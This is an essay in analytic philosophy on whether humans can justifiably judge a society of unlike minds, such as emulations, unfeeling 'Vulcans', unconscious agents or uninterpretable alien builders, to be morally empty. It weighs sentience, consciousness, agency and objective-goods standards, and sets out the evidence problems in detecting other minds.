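# Can humans judge that minds unlike their own do not matter, without understanding them?

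## What is claimed when a society is called morally empty

To call a society morally empty is to say that it contains nothing that matters morally for its own sake. People usually say this of imagined societies, such as alien civilisations or posthuman ones that might descend from ours, while granting that the society would be rich, busy and clever. The judgement has some practical importance, because anyone who thinks about the far future has to decide which futures would be worth having, and many possible futures look very little like human life. The minds in such a society, if it has any, may be "unlike minds", which differ greatly from the human mind in body, experience, thought or aims. Humans may understand such minds poorly or not at all, and it is not obvious how much understanding is needed to judge that they do not matter.

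### Bostrom's two societies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described two futures of this kind in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argued against the "Panglossian" belief that evolution, whether biological or technological, will keep leading somewhere good because it has so far.

One of the futures begins with emulations, minds that run on computers and copy the working of biological brains. Emulations can duplicate themselves, and in time engineers learn to take single mental faculties out of one mind and connect them to faculties from another. An emulation that buys its arithmetic from a specialist firm then outcompetes one that does its own, and the same goes for language and eventually for decisions about its own life. Emulations that keep all their faculties lose out, and in the end there may be no niche left for anything like a human mind. The economy that remains consists of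 modules and colonies of modules, some of them far more intelligent than anything alive today. Bostrom calls it "an uninhabited society" because it contains no being whose welfare matters.

He thinks the society would be worthless because none of its machines would be conscious, not because they would be made of silicon. He sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on processors. He compares the machines with corporations and nation states, which are highly complex but which most people value only for what they do for the humans inside them.

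In the other future, beings are still conscious but no longer play. People enjoy humour, love, art, sport and conversation for their own sake, and Bostrom suggests that the dispositions behind these pleasures were useful to our ancestors but may stop being useful. Workers without these dispositions might win every contest for resources and spend their existence on drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom judges this world less harshly, calling it "radically impoverished" rather than uninhabited. He doesn't predict either future, but claims that nobody has good grounds for ruling them out.

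Ten years later, in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom returned to the uninhabited society and called it "A Disneyland with no children", an image that stuck. The passage, which the Slate Star Codex post *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014) quotes in full, describes technological splendour with nobody there to benefit. The 2004 society lacked any being whose welfare has moral significance, and the book changed this to any being "that is conscious or whose welfare has moral significance". The "or" allows for a being that is conscious but has no welfare that counts.

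Another passage of the book partly addresses that gap. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt reprinted on a philosophy blog, Bostrom (2014) suggests that pleasure and pain might disappear because a complex artificial agent could work better with an explicit utility function (roughly, a numerical ranking of outcomes) than with rewards that feel like something. He treats the loss of consciousness as a related but "slightly more radical" possibility that could remove almost all value from the future.

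### Three claims that sound alike

"Nobody there to benefit" and "radically impoverished" are different complaints, and talk of worthless futures tends to slide from one to the other. At least three claims are in play:

- Nobody is there.
- Somebody is there, but their lives contain nothing good.
- Their lives may go well, but what they achieve is worthless.

"Nobody" here means no moral patient, that is, no being whose interests count morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal, which has moral status if there is at least some reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake, whatever the consequences for others. Consciousness and sentience come up constantly in arguments about who qualifies. Consciousness is having experiences at all, so that there is something it is like to be that being. Sentience, which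 is narrower, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

Bostrom writes that most people would assign value to an alien system as complex as a human brain only if they thought it could have conscious experience. He is probably right about most people, but some philosophers ask whether trees, species, ecosystems and even mountains have moral status. Someone who thinks a forest matters for its own sake will not agree that a society is empty just because nothing in it is conscious.

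The complaint about lives with nothing good in them concerns welfare, which is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. The words "for the one who lives it" distinguish welfare from every other kind of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a world that contains only a stunning painting by Vermeer. If the painting has aesthetic value even without viewers, its serenity is a kind of goodness, but it is not good *for* the painting, and the world contains no welfare.

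Achievement and welfare likewise do not always go together. A cathedral may be magnificent although its builders were wretched, and a contented person may spend forty years on something pointless. When Bostrom complains that fitness-maximisers would consume resources that others would have used "for more meaningful purposes", he is ranking purposes rather than judging whether anyone is happy. He does the same when he wonders whether the displays of future creatures would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak.

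A ranking of purposes needs a standard, and philosophers disagree about where moral standards get their authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists agree that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Some accounts add that these facts hold independently of human thought and practice. That addition matters most for unlike minds, so moral realism here means the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Moral anti-realism is the view that moral claims depend on the attitudes or standpoint of those who make them, or are not true at all.

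The dispute is over whether morality depends on the mind of the judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* points out that hardly anyone doubts that the moral status of an act usually depends on *some* mental facts, such as the intention behind it or the pain it causes. A realist can say that torture is wrong because of what the victim feels, and that it would be wrong even if every onlooker approved.

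Only the claim that nobody is there establishes moral emptiness by itself, and even then only if nothing but moral patients can matter. If somebody is there, their interests count, so the society contains something that matters, however dull the lives or silly the monuments. A person whose life currently has nothing good in it can still be helped or hurt. The claim that the lives are barren would imply emptiness only in an extreme form, in which nothing could ever go well or badly for these beings, and it is then hard to say how their existence differs morally from nobody being there.

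### Bad societies, and beings who count for less

A society full of suffering is bad, so it is not morally empty. Bostrom imagines a worker on a steep treadmill who will get no break until he dies, more than 49 years from now, and who wishes he had never been born. His welfare is negative, meaning that his life is worse for him than no life at all. Bostrom distinguishes between losing a better future and getting one that is bad in itself. A grim future would involve that loss and might also be bad in itself, while an empty future would involve only the loss.

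Whether a society is empty or bad affects what anyone should do about it. An empty society has nobody to rescue, but Bostrom thinks a society of miserable emulations ought to have some kind of escape hatch, even if it led only to oblivion. Calling a bad society empty is therefore a serious mistake, because it lets people ignore the victims. Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in nonhuman minds on his website Reducing Suffering, wants humans to extend something like multiculturalism to alien and posthuman societies and to see them as sources of value in their own right. He still thinks that cultural difference cannot excuse causing excessive suffering.

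Judging that a being "counts for less" is different again. Many philosophers think that moral status comes in degrees, with ordinary adult humans at the top. The philosopher Dick Timmer distinguishes two ways one being can rank below another. The reasons to protect its interests may be weaker, or fewer of its interests may be morally significant. For example, someone might accept that a rabbit counts, and that there is a reason not to kill it in a medical experiment, but hold that there is a much stronger reason not to kill a human in the same experiment.

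People can also easily see lower moral status where there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a stronger reason to save a human than a rabbit may only reflect how much more the human would lose by dying, and the two could still have the same status. So being willing to save the human first does not show that the rabbit counts for less, and it gives no support to the idea that the rabbit counts for nothing.

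### Four kinds of understanding

People who say that humans could never understand an alien mind may mean quite different kinds of failure. William James gives everyday examples of several in *On a Certain Blindness in Human Beings*, an 1899 essay about how badly people judge the worth of lives unlike their own.

*Detecting* a mind means recognizing that it is there. James imagines a fox terrier watching its owner read a novel. To the dog, the man sits like a statue for hours, staring at an object in his hands, apparently "vacant of all conscious life". The dog doesn't detect that anything is happening in the man's mind.

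*Interpreting* a mind means working out what it believes and wants. James tells of an American traveller in the African interior who came across a newspaper and eagerly read every column. The people watching offered him a high price for it because they thought it was a medicine for the eyes. They could see that he was doing something on purpose, and they couldn't tell what it was only because they didn't know the practice of reading.

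*Imagining* is grasping what another being's experience is like. The owner of a terrier knows that the dog is there and that it wants to get to the lamp-post, but he cannot grasp what the lamp-post smells like to it.

*Appreciating* means seeing why something another being values might be worth valuing. While travelling through the mountains of North Carolina, James passed newly cleared valleys full of charred stumps and crooked fences, and he thought them hideous. Then his driver told him that the people there were only happy when they were getting one of these valleys under cultivation. The settlers saw the clearings as a personal victory and as safety for their families.

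A person can have some of these without the others, as the dog owner does. One sentence from his driver was enough to correct James's mistake about the clearings, but the driver spoke his language and shared his needs for food and shelter. An observer of an alien civilisation might have no one like that to ask.

James wrote that his reflections forbid anyone to be quick to declare "forms of existence other than our own" meaningless. This answers Bostrom only in part. James asks for tolerance towards those "whom we see harmlessly interested and happy in their own ways", so he assumes that the observer has already detected a mind and has some idea of how it is faring. He also thinks that when two views of a life conflict, the party that feels more has the truer one. That rule protects the settler against the passing professor, but it doesn't protect a system that may feel nothing, because the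 observer doesn't know whether the system feels anything.

### The argument from lack of understanding

James's warning can be turned into an argument against ever calling an unlike society empty:

1. To call a society morally empty with good reason, one needs grounds for thinking that every feature that could make it matter is absent.
2. Such grounds require an understanding of the minds that are, or might be, in it.
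3. Humans lack that understanding of minds very unlike their own.
4. So humans cannot judge, with good reason, that a society of such minds is morally empty.

The qualification "with good reason" is needed because people can make whatever judgments they like. If the conclusion is correct, humans are not justified in calling the society empty, but it does not follow that they are justified in calling it valuable.

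The conclusion follows only if "understanding" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If a verdict of emptiness requires only detecting, and what humans lack is imagining, both premises could be true in some sense without supporting the conclusion. The argument therefore has to be tested separately for each kind of understanding and for each claim that "empty" may express.

Bostrom's scenario does not show that humans can make this judgement, because he stipulates that the machines are not conscious. An observer who came upon such a society would have to find out whether the machines were conscious.

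Absence is also usually harder to establish than presence. Seeing one child is enough to show that Disneyland has children in it, but showing that it has none requires checking the whole park and knowing what a child looks like. Similarly, anyone who claims that a society is morally empty has to rule out every feature that could matter, in every part of the society, and small doubts about each feature add up. Suppose that ten features might each be enough to make a society matter, and that an observer is 95% sure that each is absent. If the ten are independent, she should be only about 60% sure that all are absent (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

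They may well not be independent. If nothing can matter without consciousness, the absence of consciousness settles all ten, and a defender of emptiness only has to check for consciousness. How hard emptiness is to defend therefore depends largely on whether everything of moral importance requires some one feature.

A failed search is also stronger evidence that no mind is present when the search was more likely to find one. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a mind is present, and *d* the probability that the search would detect a mind that is present. If the search never reports a mind that is not there, then after it finds nothing, the probability that a mind is present is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). When *p* is 50%, a search that would detect nine minds in ten lowers the probability to about 9%, while a search that would detect only one in ten lowers it to about 47%.

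People can still know that something is absent. They know there is no elephant in the kitchen because they could hardly fail to notice one. This is harder with minds unlike their own, because nobody knows how easily such minds could be missed.

### Three cases

Three imagined societies will serve to test the argument.

The first consists of *emulations that care only for work*. They descend from human brains, but later modifications have removed their interest in art, romance and games. They can explain themselves in a human language, as one does in a fictional diary that Tomasik wrote. Detecting and interpreting look fairly easy here, although some people would doubt that any computer is conscious. The open questions are whether these emulations' lives go well and whether their aims are worth anything. Bostrom warns against answering by asking how one would feel in their place. An emulation's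 mood would be easy to adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, so we could tell little from its living conditions about whether it was enjoying itself.

The members of another society are *reasoners who are conscious but feel nothing good or bad*. They perceive, remember, draw conclusions and carry out plans, and there is something it is like to be them, but they are not sentient, because nothing hurts or pleases them. Bostrom's remark that pleasure and pain might vanish suggests such a society, though he does not say whether the agents he has in mind would still be conscious. An observer who knew all of this about the reasoners for certain would still have to decide whether anyone was there who mattered morally, and there would be no further facts about their feelings to help her.

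The last case is *builders whose behaviour nobody can interpret*. Something is rearranging the matter around a distant star into intricate structures. These change in ways that are plainly not random, but no human can say what they are for, or whether the idea of purpose even applies. A Slate Star Codex post describes a more extreme version, an economy of tiny agents that act so fast and so mechanically that outsiders would take it for strange physics. Scientists who captured a sphere of it one metre across would find some simple laws that it seemed to obey, and they might never realise that it contained agents. The post compares this with a plate of agar left outside. An observer who had never heard of microbes could easily attribute the white spots that appear on it to chemistry.

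## Which missing feature would make a mind worthless

Anyone who says a society doesn't matter morally assumes that some feature is necessary for mattering and that the society lacks it. Philosophers have proposed several such features: sentience, consciousness of any kind, desires or agency, and goods such as knowledge or friendship that may not depend on feeling. How much an observer has to understand about an unlike mind before concluding that it doesn't matter depends on which proposal is right.

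Someone who judges that a mind doesn't matter because it lacks some feature has to believe that the feature is necessary for mattering, but not that it is sufficient. For example, a person who calls a society empty because nothing in it is conscious could still think that a being needs more than consciousness to matter.

### Sentience and the Vulcans

On the sentience standard, a being matters only if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Joshua Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, gives two reasons why this standard is attractive. The badness of a pain is part of how it feels, so no further explanation is needed for why pain matters. Feelings also seem to give a being a stake in what happens to it. Shepherd quotes Peter Railton, who thought it "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that what is good for a person might never engage that person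 at all.

To show that a mind fails this standard, an observer has to detect that none of its experiences feels good or bad. She doesn't have to imagine its experiences, because it would have no alien kind of pain to imagine. But she can't settle the question by interpreting its behaviour. When an animal avoids something, people usually infer that it finds the thing unpleasant, but a being could in principle seek and avoid things without feeling anything about them.

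The philosopher David Chalmers described such beings in 2022 and called them Vulcans, after the unemotional aliens of *Star Trek*. A Vulcan is conscious but feels no happiness, suffering, pleasure or pain. It may still want to advance science, help those around it or build a family, and it values and pursues these goals without enjoying them. The society of reasoners who feel nothing good or bad consists of Vulcans. Chalmers thinks that killing a Vulcan would be monstrous, because it has a rich conscious life and nobody can dismiss it as they might a rock. If he is right, a being can matter without being sentient.

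A defender of the sentience standard could reply that Vulcans are impossible. Perhaps any mind capable of science would have to feel effort, curiosity, or slight satisfaction when a thought comes easily. Shepherd agrees that human thinking is full of such feelings but doubts that all thinking must be. People seem to have little trouble talking about unconscious desires and preferences and whether they are satisfied.

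David DeGrazia instead accepts that such beings are possible but denies that they matter. He imagines angels who are conscious but have no feelings, and who do some things simply because they are right. Since the angels don't care emotionally whether they succeed, he thinks they have nothing at stake. Shepherd finds both this view and Chalmers's somewhat compelling. He is drawn to DeGrazia's because a Vulcan might be morally no different from a supercomputer that one could switch off without worry.

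Much of the disagreement is about the word "care". If caring has to be emotional, DeGrazia's conclusion follows almost immediately. But a Vulcan that gives up its evenings to finish a proof, and would do so again, seems to care about the proof in some sense. Even Railton's condition might not require feelings, since a being could be drawn to its goals by valuing them. Anyone who uses the sentience standard to conclude that a society of Vulcans doesn't matter needs to explain why only emotional caring counts, although the thought experiment doesn't refute the standard itself.

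### From Vulcans to unconscious agents

Suppose that Vulcans do matter. Shepherd asks what explains it, and he finds that the obvious answer, their consciousness, doesn't explain very much.

Shepherd borrows an example from the philosopher Andrew Lee, who imagined a world with one inhabitant whose only experience is of slight brightness, neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Both judge that this world contains nothing valuable in itself. A Vulcan's experience is much richer but also neutral, and if one neutral experience is worth nothing, it is unclear why many would be worth something. Shepherd also imagines a lab-grown piece of brain tissue that works like a visual cortex and has vivid, varied images passing through it. It might be beautiful in a peculiar way, but it seems to have no more interests than a plant.

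Jonathan Birch offers a better explanation. A Vulcan has goals that it endorses on reflection, and it experiences their success or failure, even if the experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Shepherd asks why the Vulcan has to register success and failure consciously. A philosophical "zombie", an imagined being that works just as a human does but has no experiences, could also register whether its goals were succeeding.

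Shepherd thinks the best defense of consciousness appeals to "acquaintance", the direct contact that conscious subjects are supposed to have with what is before their minds. Perhaps a Vulcan's life has value because the Vulcan is in direct contact with valuable things. But many philosophers think we are acquainted only with our own experiences, and a Vulcan lacks the experiences that people most readily call valuable. Shepherd suggests that it might still have a few valuable experiences, such as a sense of selflessness in deep meditation, but these may be too rare to give its life anything like the value of a human life.

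A being can also be in touch with value in other ways. Someone can learn from testimony or inference that a sacrifice was noble, and a zombie could apparently learn this too and make plans accordingly. Shepherd's argument, put briefly, is this:

1. Vulcans matter, although nothing feels good or bad to them.
2. The best explanation is that they are in contact with things of value, or that they are agents who pursue goals.
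3. Unconscious beings could know about things of value and pursue goals.
4. So unconscious beings of this kind matter too, unless conscious contact makes a moral difference that other kinds of contact do not.

He says this puts pressure on defenders of consciousness without proving them wrong, and he invites them to find the moral difference. Few philosophers have openly argued for his side, but he names some recent exceptions, including Gwen Bradford and François Kammerer, who proposes an ethics without sentience.

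Philosophers have conflicting intuitions about whether unconscious agents matter. Shelly Kagan imagines a scientist who captures a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother rushes up and begs for its life. The robots are not sentient, but Kagan has no doubt that going ahead would be wrong, because they are agents with plans and hopes for their own lives. Uriah Kriegel objects that Kagan's use of words like "desperately" leads readers to imagine feelings that the robots don't have. Without those feelings, he thinks, the scientist is only rearranging some metal plates.

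Kriegel is right about the story, which is hard to read without picturing a frightened mother. Shepherd's example of an unconscious Vulcan avoids this problem. Unlike an ordinary zombie, the Vulcan never claims to feel anything, and it asks others only to respect its plans and values. Someone who sympathised with it would not be mistaken about its feelings. Shepherd can't find a good reason why we would owe empathy to a conscious Vulcan but not to this one.

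A more basic objection is that unconscious beings can't have plans. Declan Smithies argues that a belief is rational only if it would survive critical reflection, that reflection requires introspection, and that introspection requires consciousness. Shepherd replies that an unconscious system might have a capacity that works just like introspection. He also thinks there is good evidence that humans draw inferences and adjust their actions unconsciously. But that evidence comes from people who are conscious most of the time, so it may not be a good guide to a mind that is never conscious.

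If agency is enough to make a being matter, an observer who finds no consciousness in a society hasn't shown that nothing in it matters. She must also show that nothing in it has aims of its own, which takes interpretation. And she needs a threshold for agency, since on some permissive theories even a thermostat has desires. Shepherd sets the threshold at psychologically sophisticated beings that know something about what is valuable and plan accordingly. This excludes thermostats, but it is less clear whether it excludes large corporations, to which Bostrom compared his unconscious machines.

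### Consciousness as what makes a subject of welfare

Andrew Y. Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, defends the view that Shepherd challenges. He separates two questions about welfare that people often confuse. The first is what makes a life go better or worse, which people answer with pleasure, satisfied desires or knowledge. The second is what makes something a "welfare subject", meaning something that can do well or badly at all. Lee argues that the capacity for consciousness makes something a welfare subject. A person in dreamless sleep is therefore still one, and a society of dormant minds would contain welfare subjects even while none of them was experiencing anything.

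To support this, Andrew Lee asks whether your houseplant has a life worth living, whether you are doing better than McDonald's, and how desirable it would be to be in ChatGPT's position. These questions seem misplaced, but similar questions about any conscious being make sense. His view also explains why people stop being welfare subjects when they die. Someone who thinks a person is her body may have to say that she still exists as a corpse, but can agree that the corpse isn't doing well or badly. Finally, he prefers a theory based on a single property to one that lists several unconnected ones.

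These examples are not quite like Shepherd's unconscious agents. Houseplants have no plans, so the question about them might sound odd because they lack agency, not because they lack consciousness. ChatGPT is a closer match, but people disagree about whether it has aims of its own. Lee's stronger point is that if consciousness is not required, and plants are welfare subjects because they can flourish or wither, it is hard to say why livers, beehives and corporations are not, since they can also do well or badly in some sense. A defender of agency has to explain which of these things are welfare subjects, which Lee can avoid.

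Even if Andrew Lee is right, an unconscious society could still matter morally if things other than welfare subjects can matter. Lee assumes that being a welfare subject is enough for moral status, but he says that whether it is necessary is controversial, and his theory is compatible with the view that plants are valuable in themselves.

Andrew Lee's theory also includes beings that others would leave out. He imagines Zero, a subject who can only ever experience a neutral grey and has no desires or knowledge. Nothing could go well or badly for Zero, yet Lee counts it as a welfare subject whose welfare level is zero. He compares it to a photon, which has an electric charge of zero, whereas the number three has no charge at all. The difference affects average welfare. If a world contains one being with a welfare level of 10, adding nine Zeros lowers the average to 1, while adding nine rocks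 leaves it at 10.

On this view, a society of only Zeros still matters morally, although nobody could ever help or harm its members. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu doubt that a bare stream of neutral sensations involves any interests. Lee himself says that it is not obvious whether Zero is a welfare subject, and that a theory should be judged on clearer cases. The Vulcans don't raise the same difficulty, since they have goals that others can advance or frustrate.

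It might also seem suspicious that conscious beings have decided that consciousness is what matters. Peter Singer argues that equal interests matter equally, so favouring human interests over those of other species is a prejudice. Kagan replied that Singer favours sentient beings in the same way. Andrew Lee (2022) argues in *Speciesism and Sentientism* that the two cases differ. Nearly everyone accepts that some nonhuman animals have interests, so someone who discounts an octopus's pain is discounting a real interest. But no unconscious thing clearly has interests, so someone who thinks only conscious beings matter may not be discounting any.

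Andrew Lee says that this settles which side has more to prove, not whether unconscious beings have interests. It also depends on what philosophers currently agree about, and his examples are things like plants and corporations. Philosophers might agree less if they had to deal with a society of unconscious beings who made plans and asked to be left alone.

### Goods that may not need feeling

Some philosophers think that certain goods make a life go better even if they bring no pleasure. The usual candidates include knowledge, achievement, friendship, self-respect and the development of one's abilities. If unconscious beings can have these goods and benefit from them, a society whose members feel nothing could still contain many lives that go well.

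This standard makes it hardest to establish that a mind is empty, because an observer has to rule out every good on the list. She has to interpret the beings well enough to know what they believe and how they treat each other. She also has to appreciate what is good in their lives, but an alien friendship might not look like a friendship to her, and she could easily miss an achievement in a field humans have never thought of. The list might also be incomplete.

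A defender of consciousness can make the task easier in two ways. The first is to argue that the goods depend on consciousness. Andrew Lee cites philosophers who have argued this about knowledge, desire and friendship. If they are right, showing that a mind lacks consciousness would also show that it lacks all these goods.

The other is to say that unconscious beings can have the goods without benefiting from them. Andrew Lee compares this to mass and weight. An object's weight depends on its mass, but an object under no gravitational force has mass and no weight. In the same way, a thermostat might have a satisfied desire without being any better off. Lee doesn't hold this view about thermostats, but he thinks it is consistent. So an observer who finds knowledge and cooperation in an unconscious society can't conclude from that alone that anyone there is better off for it.

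### Whether consciousness stands out

Everyone in this debate treats consciousness as one definite thing, which a being either has or lacks. Another philosopher named Lee doubts that it is as special as that suggests. Geoffrey Lee (2012), in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, argues for a view he calls deflationary pluralism, on the assumption that reductive materialism is true. Reductive materialists hold that consciousness can be fully defined in non-mental terms. His argument has six steps:

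1. If reductive materialism is true, consciousness is a complex physical property.
2. Introspection doesn't reveal what this property consists in, so people can be conscious all their lives without finding out.
3. How significant a complex property is depends on what it consists in, perhaps together with its physical surroundings.
4. So someone who knows all the physical facts from the outside is better placed to judge the significance of consciousness than someone who merely has it.
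5. To such an observer, consciousness would look like one of a family of similar properties, none of them outstanding.
6. So a reductive materialist has reason to think that an unconscious being could have a state just as significant as consciousness.

The argument depends most on its fifth step. Geoffrey Lee asks us to imagine a brilliant alien scientist who is not conscious and whose knowledge of minds is purely theoretical. The scientist compares humans with a second group of aliens. Suppose that human consciousness turns out to be a kind of synchronised firing of neurons, at about 40 times a second, that brings together information from different parts of the mind. The second group have no neurons and bring information together in some other way, so on this assumption they are not conscious. The scientist would see two mechanisms that do much the same job and would have no reason to call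 either one special. Even if consciousness might still stand out from everything else in humans, something else could stand out just as much in the aliens.

One objection is that the scientist misses the significance of consciousness because it isn't conscious. Geoffrey Lee replies that, if materialism is true, the scientist knows what consciousness is and we don't. This is a good reply to someone who already accepts the third step. John Hawthorne argues that the same method would make many other important concepts look ordinary. Truth, for example, would be one of many similar relations between sentences and the world, yet a person who wonders whether her hair is on fire wants to know whether it is true, not whether some slightly different relation holds. If Hawthorne is right, some kinds of significance can be recognized only from the inside. Lee says a full answer would have to examine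 each concept in detail, which he does not attempt.

Geoffrey Lee makes this case about descriptive significance, which is how deep a division in nature a property marks, measured by how much the property explains. He leaves moral significance largely aside, but he notes that people think a zombie's "pain" isn't bad because they think it is nothing like real pain. If the natural difference were small, that reason would be weaker. But moral importance needn't follow explanatory importance. The circulation of the blood explains far more about an animal's life than a brief pain does, and nobody concludes that it matters more morally.

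Derek Parfit's work on personal identity is a model for Geoffrey Lee's view. Parfit thought it could be an empty question whether someone would still exist after being teleported, because the answer would tell us nothing interesting about the world. But he rejected this kind of conclusion about consciousness. In a passage that Lee quotes, Parfit imagines an insect or an extraterrestrial that wriggles as if injured, and supposes that we know everything about its behaviour and nervous system. He insisted that whether it is in great pain or is a machine that feels nothing "could not be an empty or merely verbal question".

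Most people will side with Parfit here, but much of the force of his example comes from the great pain. If we asked instead whether a Vulcan's neutral thoughts were conscious or only something very similar, it would be easier to believe that the answer didn't matter.

If deflationary pluralism also held for moral significance, an observer couldn't conclude that a society was empty just because it lacked consciousness. She would also have to rule out every other state that mattered as much, including states that humans have no word for. But she wouldn't need to imagine what it was like to be a member of that society, because the physical facts would contain everything that mattered.

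### Verdicts on the three societies

More observation would help with only some of the imagined societies. The description of the reasoners already includes every relevant fact about their feelings. An observer who is 60% confident that nothing matters without sentience should therefore be about 60% confident that nothing in their society matters, and another century of study wouldn't change her confidence. Only thinking again about cases like the Vulcans could do that (whether any standard is objectively correct is a separate question).

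The emulations that care only for work have plans and can explain them, so they meet the agency standard whether or not a computer can be conscious. Anyone who calls them empty must hold that a mind needs experience to matter, and must have evidence that the emulations lack it. Their lack of interest in art and romance isn't enough, because they might still suffer.

No standard settles whether the builders matter, because nobody knows whether they have experiences or even aims. The structures might be machinery that an extinct civilisation left running. Some people think the dead can be harmed, for instance by slander, and Andrew Lee answers that the victim would then be the earlier, conscious self. In the same way, wrecking the structures might harm the beings who once cared about them, even if nothing conscious remained.

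The table is based on the assumptions that unconscious plans are real plans, that a being benefits from goods such as knowledge just by having them, and that nothing apart from the beings themselves matters.

| Society | Sentience | Consciousness of any kind | Desires or agency | Goods such as knowledge or friendship | What "empty" depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulations that care only for work | Empty if they feel nothing good or bad | Empty if they are not conscious | Not empty | Not empty | The standard and, if it demands experience, the facts |
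| Reasoners who are conscious but feel nothing good or bad | Empty | Not empty | Not empty | Not empty | The standard alone |
| Builders whose behaviour nobody can interpret | Empty if they feel nothing good or bad | Empty if they are not conscious | Empty if they have no aims of their own | Empty if they have none of these goods | The facts, whichever standard is right |

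## Finding out whether anyone is there

If a being must be sentient or conscious to matter, an observer of the emulations or the builders has to find out whether they have experiences. Nobody can observe another being's experiences directly, even a close friend's. People infer them, and the usual methods work best on beings much like themselves.

### Inference by analogy

Philosophers call this the problem of other minds, and a traditional answer is an inference by analogy. A woman burns her hand, and the pain makes her cry out. Later she sees a man burn his hand and cry out. His body is much like hers, so she concludes that he probably felt something like her pain.

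The inference generalises from a single case, which is usually a bad idea. Someone who opens one box and finds a watch can't conclude that every box contains a watch. But if she knows that a hundred other boxes came off the same production line, she can reasonably guess that they contain watches too. Similarly, she can infer that other humans have experiences because they share her ancestry, their nervous systems developed in the same way as hers, and they describe experiences of their own.

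This support weakens as the other being becomes less similar. A dog shares much of human anatomy but can't describe its pain, and an alien might share no ancestor with humans and have a quite different chemistry. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) relied partly on analogies to investigate which animals are conscious. He thought mammals, birds and fish were more likely than not to be conscious and insects were unlikely to be, but he described his probabilities as "made-up".

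Analogy also gives little guidance about which similarities count. A chatbot writes like a human but is made of different materials, while an octopus is made of similar materials but doesn't write. To weigh these similarities, an observer would need to know which ones are relevant to consciousness, and she is relying on analogy because she doesn't know that.

When the analogy no longer applies, she loses a reason to think the other being is conscious, but she doesn't gain a reason to think it isn't. Similarly, if a box comes from an unknown factory, she has no grounds for saying whether it contains a watch or is empty.

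### Markers of sentience

Scientists who study animals often look for markers, which are observable features that count as evidence of sentience. Some are behavioural, such as nursing a wound or giving up food to avoid a shock. Others are bodily, such as receptors that respond to injury and a brain that combines their signals with other information.

A marker of consciousness rarely proves that an animal is conscious. Muehlhauser distinguishes pain from nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli, which can happen unconsciously. An animal that pulls its foot away from a flame may therefore not feel pain. He also found extreme disagreement among experts about which kinds of evidence are most informative.

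The absence of a marker is evidence against sentience only if a sentient being would probably have had it. Suppose that in some group of animals, 90% of sentient species nurse their wounds, and 20% of non-sentient species do so by reflex. An observer who gives a species a 50% chance of being sentient, and then finds that it ignores its wounds, should lower that chance to about 11%. But an emulation without a body wouldn't nurse wounds whether or not it was sentient, so if she gives it a 50% chance, the absence of wound-nursing shouldn't change her estimate.

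Markers that scientists take from humans and related animals can all fail for the same reason. If ten markers all require nerves, their absence from a being without nerves is little more evidence that no one is there than the absence of one marker.

### The Copernican argument

Instead of relying on particular markers, an observer could argue that consciousness is the best explanation of any sufficiently sophisticated behaviour. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks this argument fails. In a blog post, *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), he points out that walking takes delicate, continuous balancing that is mostly unconscious, and that chess computers beat experts without being conscious. A sceptic will also deny that consciousness is the best explanation of what aliens do, and nobody has a general theory of conscious processing that would prove the sceptic wrong.

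He prefers an argument that he developed with Jeremy Pober. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, borrow a principle from cosmologists, who assume until they have evidence to the contrary that humans don't occupy a privileged position in the universe. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A being is behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, complex communication and complex cooperation.
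2. Behavioural sophistication at about the human level has evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe.
3. Unless we have evidence to the contrary, we should assume that we are not specially privileged among these beings with respect to consciousness.
4. We would be specially privileged if only we, or we and a small proportion of the others, were conscious.
5. So we should assume that consciousness is not rare among them.
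6. If some of them are not conscious, that is unlikely to be an arbitrary fact about them. We should expect some striking difference between them and the conscious ones.
7. So we should attribute consciousness to any behaviourally sophisticated being unless we have specific grounds for doubt.

The words "goal", "communication" and "cooperation" refer here only to patterns of behaviour, as they do when biologists talk about the goals of bacteria. Schwitzgebel and Pober imagine aliens that build devices to extract food, act precisely against threats well in advance, and use flexible signals to coordinate with distant partners. An observer could recognise all this without knowing what any signal meant. Human-level sophistication is enough to presume consciousness by default, but a being that falls short of it may still be conscious.

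A thousand species is about one per billion galaxies, a cautious figure. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a 2026 working paper, Pober and Schwitzgebel cite a survey in which scientists' median estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. They also report that some astrobiologists think Earth may have the only one in the observable universe. If it does, we have no other civilisation to compare ourselves with.

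Steps 5 and 6 serve different purposes. The principle in step 3 is compatible with only 10% of sophisticated species being conscious, since we would then be fairly lucky to be conscious, but not amazingly so. Moving from "not rare" to a default presumption that each sophisticated species is conscious requires the further assumption that consciousness isn't distributed arbitrarily among them.

One objection is that everything is special under some description. Any particular five-card hand, for example, had almost no chance of being dealt. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that rarity alone isn't enough. A royal flush is special because it wins, because it strikes people as remarkable, or because it can be described in a short phrase, and their argument works with any of these accounts. They think consciousness qualifies, since many philosophers regard it as a source of value and anyone would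 be dismayed to learn they would never be conscious again. If aliens instead have the equally significant alternatives to consciousness that Geoffrey Lee describes, Schwitzgebel and Pober would restate the principle to cover those too.

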